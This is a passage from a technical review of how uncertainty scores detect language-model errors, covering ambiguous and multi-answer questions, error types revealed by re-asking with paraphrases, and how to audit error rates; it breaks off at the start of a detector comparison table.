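The method diagnoses the cause of uncertainty only when entropy passes a threshold, so it misses questions to which the model gives the same wrong answer ten times and ambiguous questions that the model always interprets the same way. Nan and colleagues also had no true labels to compare with theirs, so they had to judge their labels indirectly by how the model behaved after clarification. Tests built from questions whose cause of uncertainty is known in advance avoid this problem.

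## A matched-question test of whether scores respond to the right cause

*Why Don't You Know?* provides such a test with 539 triplets. Each triplet is one question written three ways: with a single right answer, with several valid answers, and with too little context to answer. The three versions share a subject and draw answers of similar length. So if a score does worse on one version, the cause of the uncertainty is more likely to be the reason than the topic.

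### Building the triplets

Yang, Yoo and Lee (2024), in *MAQA*, had collected 2,042 questions that each have more than one right answer. The triplets start from the 592 that originated as Google searches, which have 4.5 valid answers each on average. GPT-5 rewrote them along these lines:

| Version | Question | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | Which side in the English Civil War fought for King Charles I? | The Royalists |
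| Several valid answers | Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. | The Royalists or the Parliamentarians |
| Ambiguous | Which side fought for the king in that war? | "Which war do you mean?" |

(The several-answer question is from the dataset. The other two are invented to complete the set.)

For the single-answer version, the researchers picked one valid answer at random and GPT-5 added a clue to rule out the others. The ambiguous version is the single-answer version with a key piece of information removed, so the two should differ only in that information.

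Graduate students then checked every question, using Google to confirm the answers to the single-answer versions. They edited 67 single-answer questions and rejected 28, edited 48 several-answer questions and rejected 1, and edited 218 ambiguous questions and rejected 26. GPT-5 was worst at writing ambiguous questions. It either removed so much detail that only "Who said that?" remained, or left in enough to identify the answer. The researchers dropped the whole triplet if any of its versions failed.

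Some ambiguous questions may be answerable. One example given to GPT-5 asks which football club was the first to win "all three of those tournaments" in UEFA competition. A fan could guess which three tournaments are meant and correctly answer Juventus. Phrases like "that war" also make it obvious that something is missing. Scores might do worse on less obvious ambiguity, such as when someone asks who has won the most World Series and may not notice that the question has two readings.

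### Sixteen scores on five models

The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1. They computed 16 scores: five from token probabilities, five from agreement among samples, five that combine the two, and the model's stated confidence. For stated confidence, the model receives its own answer as input and outputs the probability that the answer is correct.

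Semantic entropy is one of the combined scores, because this version uses token probabilities. Another is semantic density, which measures how much of the sampled probability lies close in meaning to the greedy answer:

SD = (p_g + Σ pᵢkᵢ) / (p_g + Σ pᵢ).

Here p_g is the probability of the greedy answer, averaged over its tokens, and pᵢ is the corresponding probability for each distinct sample. The weight kᵢ ranges from 0 for a sample that contradicts the greedy answer to 1 for one with the same meaning. If the greedy answer has a probability of 0.8, a paraphrase 0.6 and a contradicting answer 0.2, the density is 1.4/1.6 ≈ 0.88, where a higher density means lower uncertainty.

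GPT-5 graded the responses. For an ambiguous question, it counted a response as correct only if the model asked for clarification, pointed out the problem or declined to answer. A person who regraded 450 responses agreed with GPT-5 at least 98% of the time on each version.

The models responded to ambiguity in one of these ways in only 23 of 2,695 cases, so nearly every response to an ambiguous question counts as an error. To do well, a score has to rank those responses as more uncertain than correct answers to clear questions. The low count is weak evidence of how the same models behave in an ordinary chat, because the prompt required one short sentence with "only the answer".

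The table shows the average PRR over the five models, counting only the first 75% of rejections. Sequence probability, the simplest of the 16 scores, is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability.

| Score | Single-answer | Several-answer | Single-answer and ambiguous | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
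| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

All 16 scores have their highest average on single-answer questions, the kind most benchmarks use. Semantic density leads there but falls behind semantic entropy in every other setting. When all three versions are mixed, sequence probability comes within 0.01 of semantic entropy without resampling.

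The damage from ambiguous questions looks larger in PRR than in AUROC. Adding ambiguous questions to the single-answer ones lowers the average AUROC of semantic entropy only from 0.79 to 0.74. With GPT-4.1, the PRR of sequence probability falls from 0.495 to 0.424, while its AUROC rises slightly, from 0.722 to 0.729. The added questions also raise GPT-4.1's error rate from 5% to 53%, and PRR can change with the error rate even if the ranking is no worse. With all three versions mixed, semantic entropy still has an average AUROC of 0.72, so it remains useful, but clearly less than a single-answer benchmark would suggest.

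### Larger models lose more when several answers are valid

The averages hide a split between models. This table shows how PRR changes from single-answer to several-answer questions:

| Model | Semantic entropy | Semantic density | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.611 → 0.640 | 0.741 → 0.528 | 0.427 → 0.201 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.605 → 0.484 | 0.589 → 0.401 | 0.437 → 0.338 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.533 → 0.530 | 0.470 → 0.490 | 0.572 → 0.400 |
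| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.743 → 0.237 | 0.814 → 0.320 | 0.764 → 0.076 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.454 → 0.252 | 0.605 → 0.220 | 0.855 → 0.295 |

Four of the 16 scores improve slightly with Llama 3.1 8B, and seven improve slightly with Qwen. All 16 get worse with the other three models, most of all with Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers suggest that a small model may have learned only one of the valid answers and repeat it, while a larger one has learned several and divides its probability among them. This is plausible, but grading may also contribute. The three smaller models are more accurate when any of several answers will do, as one would expect. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 are slightly less accurate on these questions, with GPT-4.1 falling from 95% to 92%. Some of the answers marked wrong may be valid but missing from the list, or may name several right items and one wrong one, which the grader counts as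 incorrect. The clues in the single-answer versions may also help large models more than small ones. GPT-4.1 gave only 28 wrong answers to the single-answer questions and 44 to the several-answer ones, so even a few grading mistakes could change its PRR noticeably.

In an appendix, the researchers repeat the test on two reasoning models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6. They had no token probabilities for these, so they used four agreement scores and the models' stated confidence.

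| Model | Score | Single-answer | Several-answer | Single-answer and ambiguous | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Eccentricity (spread of the samples) | 0.745 | 0.392 | 0.435 | 0.385 |
| GPT-5.4 | Stated confidence | 0.625 | 0.475 | 0.577 | 0.542 |
| GPT-5.6 | Eccentricity | 0.583 | 0.278 | 0.250 | 0.243 |
| GPT-5.6 | Stated confidence | 0.478 | 0.209 | 0.387 | 0.422 |

The overall pattern is the same, but stated confidence is now the best of the five scores on the full mixture. On the five older models, it had the second-lowest average of the 16 scores. An auditor of a reasoning model should therefore include stated confidence in any comparison rather than rule it out because of results from 2024 or 2025.

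### Opposite mistakes on several-answer and ambiguous questions

Suppose a user asks for an animal that lives in the desert, and a model knows N equally good answers. If it divides its probability evenly, each answer has a probability of 1/N, and the sequence-probability score is

−log(1/N) = log N.

When a model is equally likely to name any of four animals, all of them correct answers, its score is log 4, or 1.39 nats. A model that guesses blindly among four opening dates for a footbridge gets the same score. Semantic entropy for the animal question is also log 4, because the four animals differ in meaning.

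A single higher threshold for several-answer questions would not solve the problem, because the number of valid answers varies from question to question. A correct answer to a question with ten valid answers scores 2.30, while a guess between two dates scores 0.69. The correct answer therefore looks less reliable than the guess, which lowers both AUROC and PRR.

Ambiguous questions can cause the opposite mistake, because a model may settle on one reading, such as the English Civil War for "that war", and repeat the same answer. Other models switch between readings, which raises the score. Agreement therefore depends on both the question's ambiguity and how the model handles it.

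An operator can't correct both mistakes by moving a single threshold. Raising it flags fewer of the answers about desert animals but lets through more of the confident answers about "that war", and lowering it does the reverse.

This account fits scores based on probabilities or agreement. But a model can state 99% confidence in "camel" no matter how many other desert animals it knows, so the account doesn't explain why stated confidence loses the most on questions with several answers, from 0.611 to 0.262 on average.

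The effect may be milder if the model is asked for every valid answer instead of one. Yang and colleagues asked for full lists and measured correctness by precision, the share of the listed answers that are right. With Llama 3 8B, the AUROC of the highest token probability fell from 0.82 on single-answer knowledge questions to 0.70 on multi-answer ones. With Mistral 7B, the AUROC of token entropy stayed at 0.69. They conclude that entropy and agreement among samples remain useful when a question has several answers. A model that lists every answer doesn't have to choose between them, so its samples should differ less. Asking for a full list could therefore be a simple remedy, but a fair test would have to compare the two phrasings on the same questions.

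### Why the usual guarantee disappears

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically why uncertainty scores work on questions with a single answer and what goes wrong on others. The paper calls a question ambiguous if it has several valid answers and no clarification could reduce them to one. For example, metformin is one of several valid answers to the question of which medication to take for type 2 diabetes.

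They compare the model's probabilities over answers, p, with a true distribution, p*. The total uncertainty is the cross-entropy between the two, which splits into

CE(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p).

The entropy H(p*) is the variety in the true answers, and counts as aleatoric. The KL divergence is the distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones, and counts as epistemic. The argument then runs as follows:

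1. **One right answer.** All of p* is on a single answer, so H(p*) is 0 and the epistemic part is −log p(right answer). It is large exactly when the model gives the right answer a low probability.
2. **High entropy.** If the model's probabilities are spread out, no answer can have a high probability, and this includes the right one. With two possible answers and an entropy of 0.69 nats, each has a probability of 0.5, so the epistemic part must be 0.69. High entropy guarantees high epistemic uncertainty.
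3. **Low entropy.** If nearly all the probability is on one answer, that answer is either right or badly wrong. No score can exclude the second case, but it must be rare if the model performs well on average.
4. **Several valid answers.** Now p* can be any distribution. If the model gives two answers 50% each and both are equally valid, the epistemic part is 0. If only one is valid, it is 0.69. The model's probabilities are identical in both cases, so nothing computed from them can tell the cases apart.

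The third step has a formula. Let L be the model's average value of −log p(right answer). Among questions with entropy below a threshold, the share on which the model gives the right answer a probability of at least γ is at least

1 − L / (−log(1 − γ) × q),

where q is the share of all questions that fall below the threshold. An entropy of 0.2 nats or less implies that the top answer has a probability of at least 0.95. If L is 0.3 and half of the questions meet this threshold, the bound is 1 − 0.3/(3.0 × 0.5) = 80%. With L at 1.5, it drops to 0 and guarantees nothing. Even for single-answer questions, then, the theory allows a fair number of confident errors, and more for weaker models.

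Comparing several models doesn't solve the problem in the fourth step. If each of three models is certain of a different answer, the classical formula counts their disagreement as missing knowledge. But if all three answers are equally valid, the average of their predictions equals p*.

To test the theory, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with a known p*, so they took questions with several answers from MAQA and AmbigQA and estimated p* by counting how often English Wikipedia supports each answer. A program searched for passages containing the answer and keywords from the question, and an entailment model checked that each passage states the fact. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, so the estimated p* is 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. The datasets, MAQA* and AmbigQA*, have 468 and 2,553 questions. Counts from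 two other large text collections gave similar distributions.

The table shows how often each score correctly orders two questions by their epistemic uncertainty. Random guessing would give 0.5. The ranges cover base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B.

| Score | TriviaQA (one answer) | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
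| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Linear probe on hidden states | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |

Performance falls as the entropy of p* rises, and on questions where that entropy is highest, many scores order the pairs worse than chance. Probes do little better, though the theory doesn't cover them and they can use information that isn't in the output.

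These results look much worse than those from the triplets, mainly because the two studies test different things. The triplets test whether a score can identify wrong answers, while Tomov and colleagues test whether it can measure how far a model's probabilities are from Wikipedia's frequencies. A model that gives heat a probability of 0.98 and fuel and oxygen 0.01 each always answers correctly about the fire triangle, but its epistemic uncertainty is 1.9 nats because it almost never mentions fuel or oxygen. Someone looking for false statements has no reason to flag it. The near-random figures therefore show that the scores fail to measure knowledge of the whole set of answers, not that the scores are equally bad at detecting errors.

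Wikipedia's frequencies may also not be the right target. They may be reasonable for the fire triangle, but how often a text mentions a diabetes drug is a poor guide to how often a doctor should prescribe it. The researchers checked that their results hold under moderate changes to p*, but this can't show what p* should be.

### Adding a signal for ambiguity

If a score can't tell why answers vary, a second signal might. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, train one classifier to estimate the probability a that a question is ambiguous, and two others to predict errors, one for ambiguous questions and one for clear ones. The combined prediction is

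(1 − a) × (prediction for clear questions) + a × (prediction for ambiguous questions).

High semantic entropy can then count as strong evidence of error on a clear question and weak evidence on an ambiguous one. A second design uses a single error predictor and adjusts its output in proportion to *a*.

These are the PRR values for Qwen3 14B with the two-predictor design. "True labels" means the system used the datasets' own ambiguity labels instead of its estimate.

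| Questions | Scores used | No ambiguity signal | Estimated ambiguity | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | Semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.471 |
| AmbigQA | Six scores together | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.575 |
| TriviaQA | Semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.759 | 0.673 |
| TriviaQA | Six scores together | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.788 |

The signal improves semantic entropy by about 0.1 but adds little when the predictor already has six scores. Estimated ambiguity also helps semantic entropy more than the true labels do, which is odd because the classifier's AUROC is only about 0.73 on AmbigQA and 0.62 on TriviaQA. Staliūnaitė and her co-authors suggest that a probability carries more information than a yes-or-no label. Another likely reason is that the estimate carries information about errors as well as ambiguity. Results for the weakest of the six scores, which measures how repeated prompting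 changes the answers, support this explanation. On TriviaQA, its PRR rises from 0.204 to 0.568 with estimated ambiguity but falls to 0.196 with the true labels.

The reported gains may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the predictor's settings on the same questions they used for the final figures. They also tested yes-or-no questions with conflicting evidence, such as whether the Middle Ages were the Dark Ages. On these, the true labels raised the PRR of the six scores from 0.499 to 0.967. But both "yes" and "no" count as correct on the ambiguous questions in that set, so knowing that a question is labeled ambiguous is enough to know that either answer will be marked correct.

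The treatment of ambiguous questions matters more than any of these details. For example, "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" can be answered with 256, the total, or 21, the number before the difficulty stops rising. Semantic entropy alone gave a predicted error risk of 74%, and adding the ambiguity signal lowered it to almost zero. Staliūnaitė and colleagues count this as an improvement because either number is acceptable. *Why Don't You Know?* counts either number as wrong if the model doesn't ask what the user meant. A detector tuned for one rule would do badly under the other, so an operator first has to decide whether a correct answer to the wrong reading is an error. Such an answer may be harmless in a trivia app but probably isn't when the question is about a drug dose.

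### Asking before answering in medicine

In *Mind the Ambiguity*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) use the signal to trigger a clarifying question. Their example of a risky query is "Can I take ibuprofen for pain?" from a user who doesn't mention their age or medical history.

The clear questions came from three medical datasets. A language model such as GPT-4o rewrote each one to be vague by leaving out clinical details, using less specific words or adding a mild contradiction. A linear probe was then trained to separate clear questions from vague ones, using the answering model's activations at the last token of the prompt, before that model has written anything. If the probe's score is above 0.5, the system asks the user for details.

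Across four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the probe's AUROC for spotting vague questions ranged from 0.89 to nearly 1, compared with 0.45 to 0.62 for semantic entropy. The probe also added little delay. The slowest model took 1.2 seconds per question with the probe and 26 seconds with semantic entropy.

These high figures may partly reflect how the questions were made. All the vague ones are machine rewrites, so the probe could be responding to the style of the rewriting or to the detail it removed. Testing on a dataset the probe hasn't seen doesn't rule out the style explanation, because the same kind of rewriting produced its vague questions. On the naturally ambiguous questions of AmbigQA, the hidden-state features tested by Staliūnaitė and colleagues reached only 0.71 to 0.73 with Llama 3.1 8B.

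With clarification, accuracy on the vague questions rose by an average of 9.5 percentage points. For Qwen2.5 7B on questions adapted from MedQA, it rose from 48.6% to 59.4%. The experiment simulated the user's reply by replacing each flagged question with its original, clear version, but a real patient may not know which details matter, or may leave the conversation. The accuracy test also contained only vague questions, so a system that asked for clarification every time would have scored at least about as well. The test therefore doesn't measure how often the probe would bother users who had already been clear, which a hospital would want to know before installing it.

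The probe assesses only how a question is worded. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that if a patient clearly describes the wrong medication, the question looks complete and the system answers it.

### Long answers, tools and real users

All of these studies use short questions, and nearly all expect short answers. A page of advice can combine every cause of uncertainty. One sentence may depend on how the model read the request, the next may list two of five valid options, and a third may contain an invented date. Methods that compare sampled pages would find disagreement in all three sentences, but only the date is necessarily false.

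When a model has access to tools, a search may supply the missing fact or return documents that each support a different reading of the question. An agent that edits files or sends messages may act on its first reading, and then a warning attached to the final answer comes too late.

How a score behaves also depends on the mix of questions. The combined setting of the triplet test has equal numbers of each version, which makes comparisons fair but doesn't match any particular product. Staliūnaitė and colleagues report that more than half of the natural search queries examined for AmbigQA were ambiguous. The share could be very different for a coding assistant or an insurance chatbot, and earlier messages in a conversation may already explain which war "that war" was. To predict how a score will behave in their own system, operators would have to label a sample of real conversations by cause,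 with the earlier messages included.

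## Asking again in other words to sort errors by type

Unlike the triplet test, which changed a question's meaning, rephrasing keeps the meaning the same and lets an auditor check whether the model can produce the right answer at all. Better wording may fix some errors, while others probably need an outside source. Kim and colleagues made this distinction into a rule for sorting wrong answers, then tested how 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations handle each type.

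### The sorting rule

The rule applies to questions with a known answer. If the model's first answer is right, there is nothing to sort. If not, the auditor asks again many times, varying the wording, the accompanying instruction and the sampling settings, without adding any hints. The label depends on all the answers together, including the first:

1. If any answer is right, the error is wording-dependent (even if it was a new instruction or sampling setting that corrected it).
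2. If no answer is right but at least one expresses doubt, the label is expressed uncertainty.
3. If every answer is wrong and none expresses doubt, the error is persistent.

Take the question "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?", to which the answer is Oasis. Suppose a model first answers "The Smiths". Here are three invented ways the re-asking could go:

| Asked again with | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
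|---|---|---|---|
| New wording | The Smiths | The Smiths | The Smiths |
| New instruction | Oasis | I don't know | Joy Division |
| Temperature 0.7 | The Smiths | The Stone Roses | The Stone Roses |
| Label | Wording-dependent | Expressed uncertainty | Persistent |

The wrong answers in case 3 differ, but the right one never appears. A paraphrase beginning "Which Britpop band" would break the rule because it narrows down the answer.

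When the question is reworded and asked again, a single right answer or admission of doubt outweighs any number of confident wrong answers. In all three cases, a user who asked only once would have received the same false statement.

### How many paraphrases it takes

Kim and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B answer questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA from memory. They asked each question under 450 combinations of 30 paraphrases, three instructions to give only the answer, and five sampling settings. A second labelling scheme added a fourth instruction, to say "I don't know" if uncertain.

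Few auditors could run all 30 paraphrases, so the researchers checked how many are enough. They measured agreement with the full set using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa reached about 0.8 with ten paraphrases. Sampling settings mattered less. The text of Llama's answers was identical across settings only 34% of the time, but the labels agreed 85% of the time. The researchers therefore recommend about ten paraphrases with greedy or low-temperature decoding.

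Ten paraphrases will still miss some right answers. For a typical wording-dependent error, Gemma answered only 17% of the paraphrases correctly and Llama 13%. If four of 30 paraphrases produce the right answer, a random ten will include none of those four about 18% of the time. If only one does, the chance of missing it is 67%. Adding paraphrases can reclassify a persistent error as wording-dependent but never the reverse, so the persistent share can only shrink as testing continues.

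Lucky guesses also shrink the group of facts that the model is judged unable to retrieve. A model with a 5% chance of guessing right on each independent try has a 79% chance of at least one right answer in 30 tries, and the rule would then treat the fact as one the model can retrieve. Kim and colleagues checked whether the paraphrases contained hints and found that, on average, they made the right answer no more probable than the original wording did, but this doesn't rule out lucky guesses.

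### What detectors missed and what methods corrected

The table sorts the wrong answers into types using ten paraphrases and shows how seven uncertainty-based methods performed on each type. A higher score means a hallucination is more likely, according to the method. The last two rows give the share of flagged errors that the methods corrected.

| Measure | Instructions | Wording-dependent | Persistent | Expressed uncertainty |
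|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong answers | Answer only | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| Share of wrong answers | "I don't know" allowed | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| Missed by detectors | Answer only | 35.6% | 34.2% | 22.9% |
| Missed by detectors | "I don't know" allowed | 35.9% | 50.4% | 30.8% |
| Average score | Answer only | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Average score | "I don't know" allowed | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
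| Corrected | Answer only | 29.5% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Corrected | "I don't know" allowed | 30.4% | 2.2% | 0.4% |

Allowing models to answer "I don't know" cut persistent errors from 36% to 4% of wrong answers. A single "I don't know" in dozens of attempts is enough to change an error's label, so the drop doesn't mean that the models reliably admitted ignorance. The experiment also doesn't show how often the instruction would make a model decline a question it could have answered correctly.

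The detectors missed half of the persistent errors that remained. They gave their highest scores to cases labelled as expressed uncertainty, which Kim and colleagues count as a failure because an admission of doubt is not a hallucination. But the detectors worked only from the original question, without the extra instruction. Of the 32 percentage points labelled as expressed uncertainty in the second scheme, at least 30 had been persistent errors in the first. In those cases the model had given a confident false answer to the original question, which an operator would want a detector to flag.

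The scores fit this reading, since the average of 0.57 and 0.42, weighted by group size, is about 0.55, close to the 0.54 that persistent errors scored before the extra instruction split them. The detectors seem to pick up doubt that a model would express if invited to, and they do worse on errors where it would express none.

The 50.4% miss rate also applies to a small group. Among 1,000 wrong answers, the detectors would miss about 20 of the 40 persistent errors but 230 of the 640 wording-dependent ones. The rate is an average across methods that differ widely, with a standard deviation of 33.5 percentage points. The comparison also covers only wrong answers, so it doesn't measure how many right answers each detector flagged, and a detector could avoid missing any errors by flagging every answer.

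The two types of error differ much more in how often they are corrected than in how often they are detected. This is partly a result of the sorting, because a method that asks the question again is unlikely to fix an error that survived hundreds of new attempts. Methods that supply outside knowledge also corrected fewer persistent errors than wording-dependent ones, which is more informative. They fixed about 20% of the persistent errors, far more than the other methods did, but added information helps only if it contains the missing fact.

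### Which signal suits which error

Kim and colleagues also grouped the uncertainty methods by the signal they use:

- **Stated doubt** was best for detecting expressed uncertainty and worst for persistent errors, since a confident false answer contains no words of doubt.
- **Disagreement among samples** was best for correcting wording-dependent errors.
- **Internal activations** were best for detecting persistent errors, and detected them more often than wording-dependent ones.

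Each group contains only two to four methods, and some methods belong to more than one group, so this is weak evidence by itself. But other studies support parts of the finding.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, separated errors that a model repeats from errors that vary. They drew 15 answers at a temperature of 0.5 and called an error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the greedy answer. Some of these errors might disappear with new wording, so they are not necessarily persistent in the sense used here. The table gives AUROC ranges for four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions:

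| Signal | Errors that vary | Errors repeated in all samples |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| That probe plus one on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy measures disagreement between answers, so it was bound to do badly on errors chosen for their lack of disagreement. P(True) and the probes use other signals, so their lower values are better evidence that repeated errors are hard to detect. A probe can still use activations to separate many of these errors from right answers, at least when it is trained and tested on the same kind of question. When the probes were trained on one dataset and tested on the other, their values for repeated errors fell to 0.69–0.79.

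The second model reads the first model's answer, which helps because different models often repeat different errors. Qwen2.5 14B gave the same wrong answer every time on some questions, and Llama 3.1 70B did so on only 9.6% of them.

In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of the difficulty comes from the sorting. They sampled three answers per question and called a wrong answer "Ghost" if at least two of the three matched and "Flickering" if all three differed. In one Ghost error, a model asked what sport Masahito Noto plays answered "baseball" all three times, although he plays football.

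Disagreement among the three answers detected varying errors better than repeated ones, by 0.35 to 0.46 AUROC. When the answers were scored instead by differences in their full wording or embeddings, with the errors grouped as before, the gap shrank to 0.08 to 0.29 but remained in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. Some circularity remains because these measures still compare the same three answers used to group the errors.

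A stricter test used signals recorded while the model produced a single answer. This was possible only with the study's two diffusion models, which fill in masked words over many steps instead of writing from left to right. Repeated errors were again harder to detect. The difference was statistically clear on all three datasets for one model but on only one dataset for the other.

The share of errors that repeat also depends heavily on the model, ranging from 16% to 77% across the 12 combinations. The two diffusion models both failed on 347 questions. On 181 of these, the errors repeated in the first model and varied in the second, while the reverse happened on only 17. Error labels from one model therefore can't substitute for those of another.

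A different internal signal comes from Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*. Their idea is that a model learns true facts from many contexts, which makes them robust, whereas a repeated error often rests on a few memorised patterns. To test an answer, they add random noise to the numbers that represent the question. They then compare the gradient before and after, where the gradient is the change to the model's weights that would make the answer more probable. The score is

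S = ‖g‖ × (1 − cos(g, g′)),

where g and g′ are the gradients without and with noise, ‖g‖ is the size of the first, and cos is 1 if they point the same way. For a gradient of size 2, a cosine of 0.95 gives a score of 0.1, and a cosine of 0.4 gives 1.2.

The noise acts like a rewording of the question, but makes a smaller change than any actual rewording could. Liew and colleagues report that their score detects confident errors better than entropy or earlier activation-based methods. But a popular misconception, like a well-learned fact, can appear in many contexts, so the score might not distinguish the two. The method also requires white-box access to the model.

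### Whether a persistent error means missing knowledge

Kim and colleagues suggest that persistent errors probably involve facts that the model lacks or can't retrieve, and that fixing them is likely to require outside knowledge or retraining. The choice of remedy depends partly on whether the fact is missing or just hard to retrieve, which re-asking can't determine.

The Oasis question comes from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), in which Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested the difference on 13 models with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first gave a model the article text leading up to a fact and had it supply the fact. They counted the fact as stored if more than half of the model's gradable answers were right. Then they asked about the same fact without the article.

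GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning first. When allowed to reason, models trained to do so recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts they had failed to recall directly. The first test's results may be somewhat too high, because the article could help a model guess, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable facts.

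In the re-asking experiment, the three main instructions were to give only the answer. Some of the persistent errors might therefore disappear if the model could reason first. An auditor can try this before adding a search system.

Even thousands of failed attempts can't prove that a model lacks a fact. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes an experiment with 1,000 sampled answers per question. On 56% of the questions, every answer was wrong. In some cases the model's internal states still identified the right answer, although the model almost never produced it.

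The choice of prompts matters as well as their number. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) found questions that a model consistently answered correctly when asked directly, then used other prompts that led it to answer some wrongly. The model made some of these errors confidently, and those tended to recur across prompts. If all of an auditor's paraphrases resemble the prompt that failed, such an error will look persistent even though the model would answer correctly if asked directly.

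Simhi and colleagues also checked their sorting by adjusting the model's activations to steer it towards true answers. This corrected up to 22% of the errors on facts the model had shown it could produce, and less than 8% of the others. Sorting errors by whether the model had shown it could produce the fact can therefore help predict which ones steering will correct, though most errors in both groups remained.

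### Right answers that change with the prompt

The re-asking rule doesn't cover correct first answers, some of which are lucky. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) tested both correct and incorrect answers from 16 models on eight benchmarks. They presented each multiple-choice question in several ways, for example by shuffling the options. They counted a question as consistent if two randomly chosen versions had at least an 80% chance of getting the same answer.

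On Med-HALT, a medical test, Llama 2 13B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct were both right about 35% of the time, and their accuracy barely changed when the questions were reworded. But the first model changed its answer on 61% of the questions and the second on only 31%. New wording can correct some answers and spoil others, so the average stays the same. This helps to explain why Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of phrasing on overall performance, while re-asking corrected most of the errors in the other experiment.

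An audit that re-asks only the questions a system got wrong will overstate how often the system is reliably right. In Ganesh and colleagues' study, models typically had an accuracy of 25% to 30% on Med-HALT and on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, but only 15% to 20% of their answers were consistently right. When questions were reworded, the models mostly repeated their errors on TruthfulQA, while far more of their errors on Med-HALT varied.

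In tests by Ganesh and colleagues, detectors responded more dependably to consistency than to correctness, but they did carry some information about correctness. Average detector scores differed significantly between consistent and inconsistent answers in 11 of 12 tests, and between right and wrong answers in six. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that detectors respond to consistency and not to correctness, which is a stronger claim than these figures support.

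Rewording a question also tests the search component in a system that retrieves documents. Paraphrases sometimes led the search to return different documents, and some errors that had been consistent without retrieval began to vary. To tell whether the model or the search caused an answer to change, an auditor has to record which documents each wording retrieved.

### How researchers define hallucination

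Whether "I don't know" counts as a hallucination affects every error rate in this field. Kim and colleagues examined 91 papers about text with "hallucination" in the title, published at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. They sorted the definitions into four groups:

| What counts as a hallucination | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Any factual error | 40% |
| A confident or plausible error | 35% |
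| Text unfaithful to a supplied source | 21% |
| A contradiction within one response | 4% |

Only about a quarter of the papers acknowledged that hallucination and uncertainty are different. The researchers also surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers. All but one said the two should be distinguished, but only four said they had distinguished them in their own work.

The survey is small, and its title search missed important work, including both semantic entropy papers, because one lacks the search term in its title and the other appeared in a journal. Still, readers can't assume that two published hallucination rates count the same errors. Kim and colleagues recommend reporting persistent errors, wording-dependent errors and expressed uncertainty separately.

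They also found that 15% of the papers concluded that a model needed new knowledge, and most of those papers had not tested whether rephrasing would remove the error. Trying ten paraphrases usually takes much less effort than trying a retrieval system.

### An audit tool that needs an answer key

The rule applies only to answers already known to be wrong, and someone must also grade the answer to each paraphrase, so it is suited to audits and not to run-time detection. For a test set with 100 wrong answers, asking ten paraphrases of each question would take 1,000 more calls to the model, plus the work of checking that the paraphrases keep the meaning.

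A run-time version would have to predict the type of error from a single answer. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) offers some evidence that this is possible, because classifiers predicted error types from a model's activations well above chance on trivia questions. Those error types were defined differently, however, and nobody has yet shown that the same approach can predict the labels produced by re-asking.

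The shares of each type will also differ between systems. Kim and colleagues ran the full comparison on two fairly small models and don't report how many questions they labelled. Tan and colleagues tested models with 1 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger models made far fewer errors that vary between samples but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. If that pattern holds in today's largest systems, repeated errors, which sampling can't detect, will make up a larger share of the total.

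## How to run an audit with uncertainty scores

Every detector described so far misses some kind of error, and errors that a model repeats are the hardest to catch, so an auditor can't work out a system's error rate from uncertainty scores alone. People, or an automatic grader that people have tested, still have to check some of the answers. The auditor can use the scores to choose which answers to check, so that the same amount of checking gives a more precise estimate of the error rate.

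The auditor first has to decide what counts as an error, including whether to count "I don't know", a correct answer to the wrong reading of a question, or a true claim that the documents don't mention. The questions should come from the system's own traffic, because an insurance chatbot's error rate on trivia is a poor guide to its error rate on customers' questions.

### Choosing a detector

| Detector | Access | Extra answers per question | Labels | Errors it catches best | Errors it misses |
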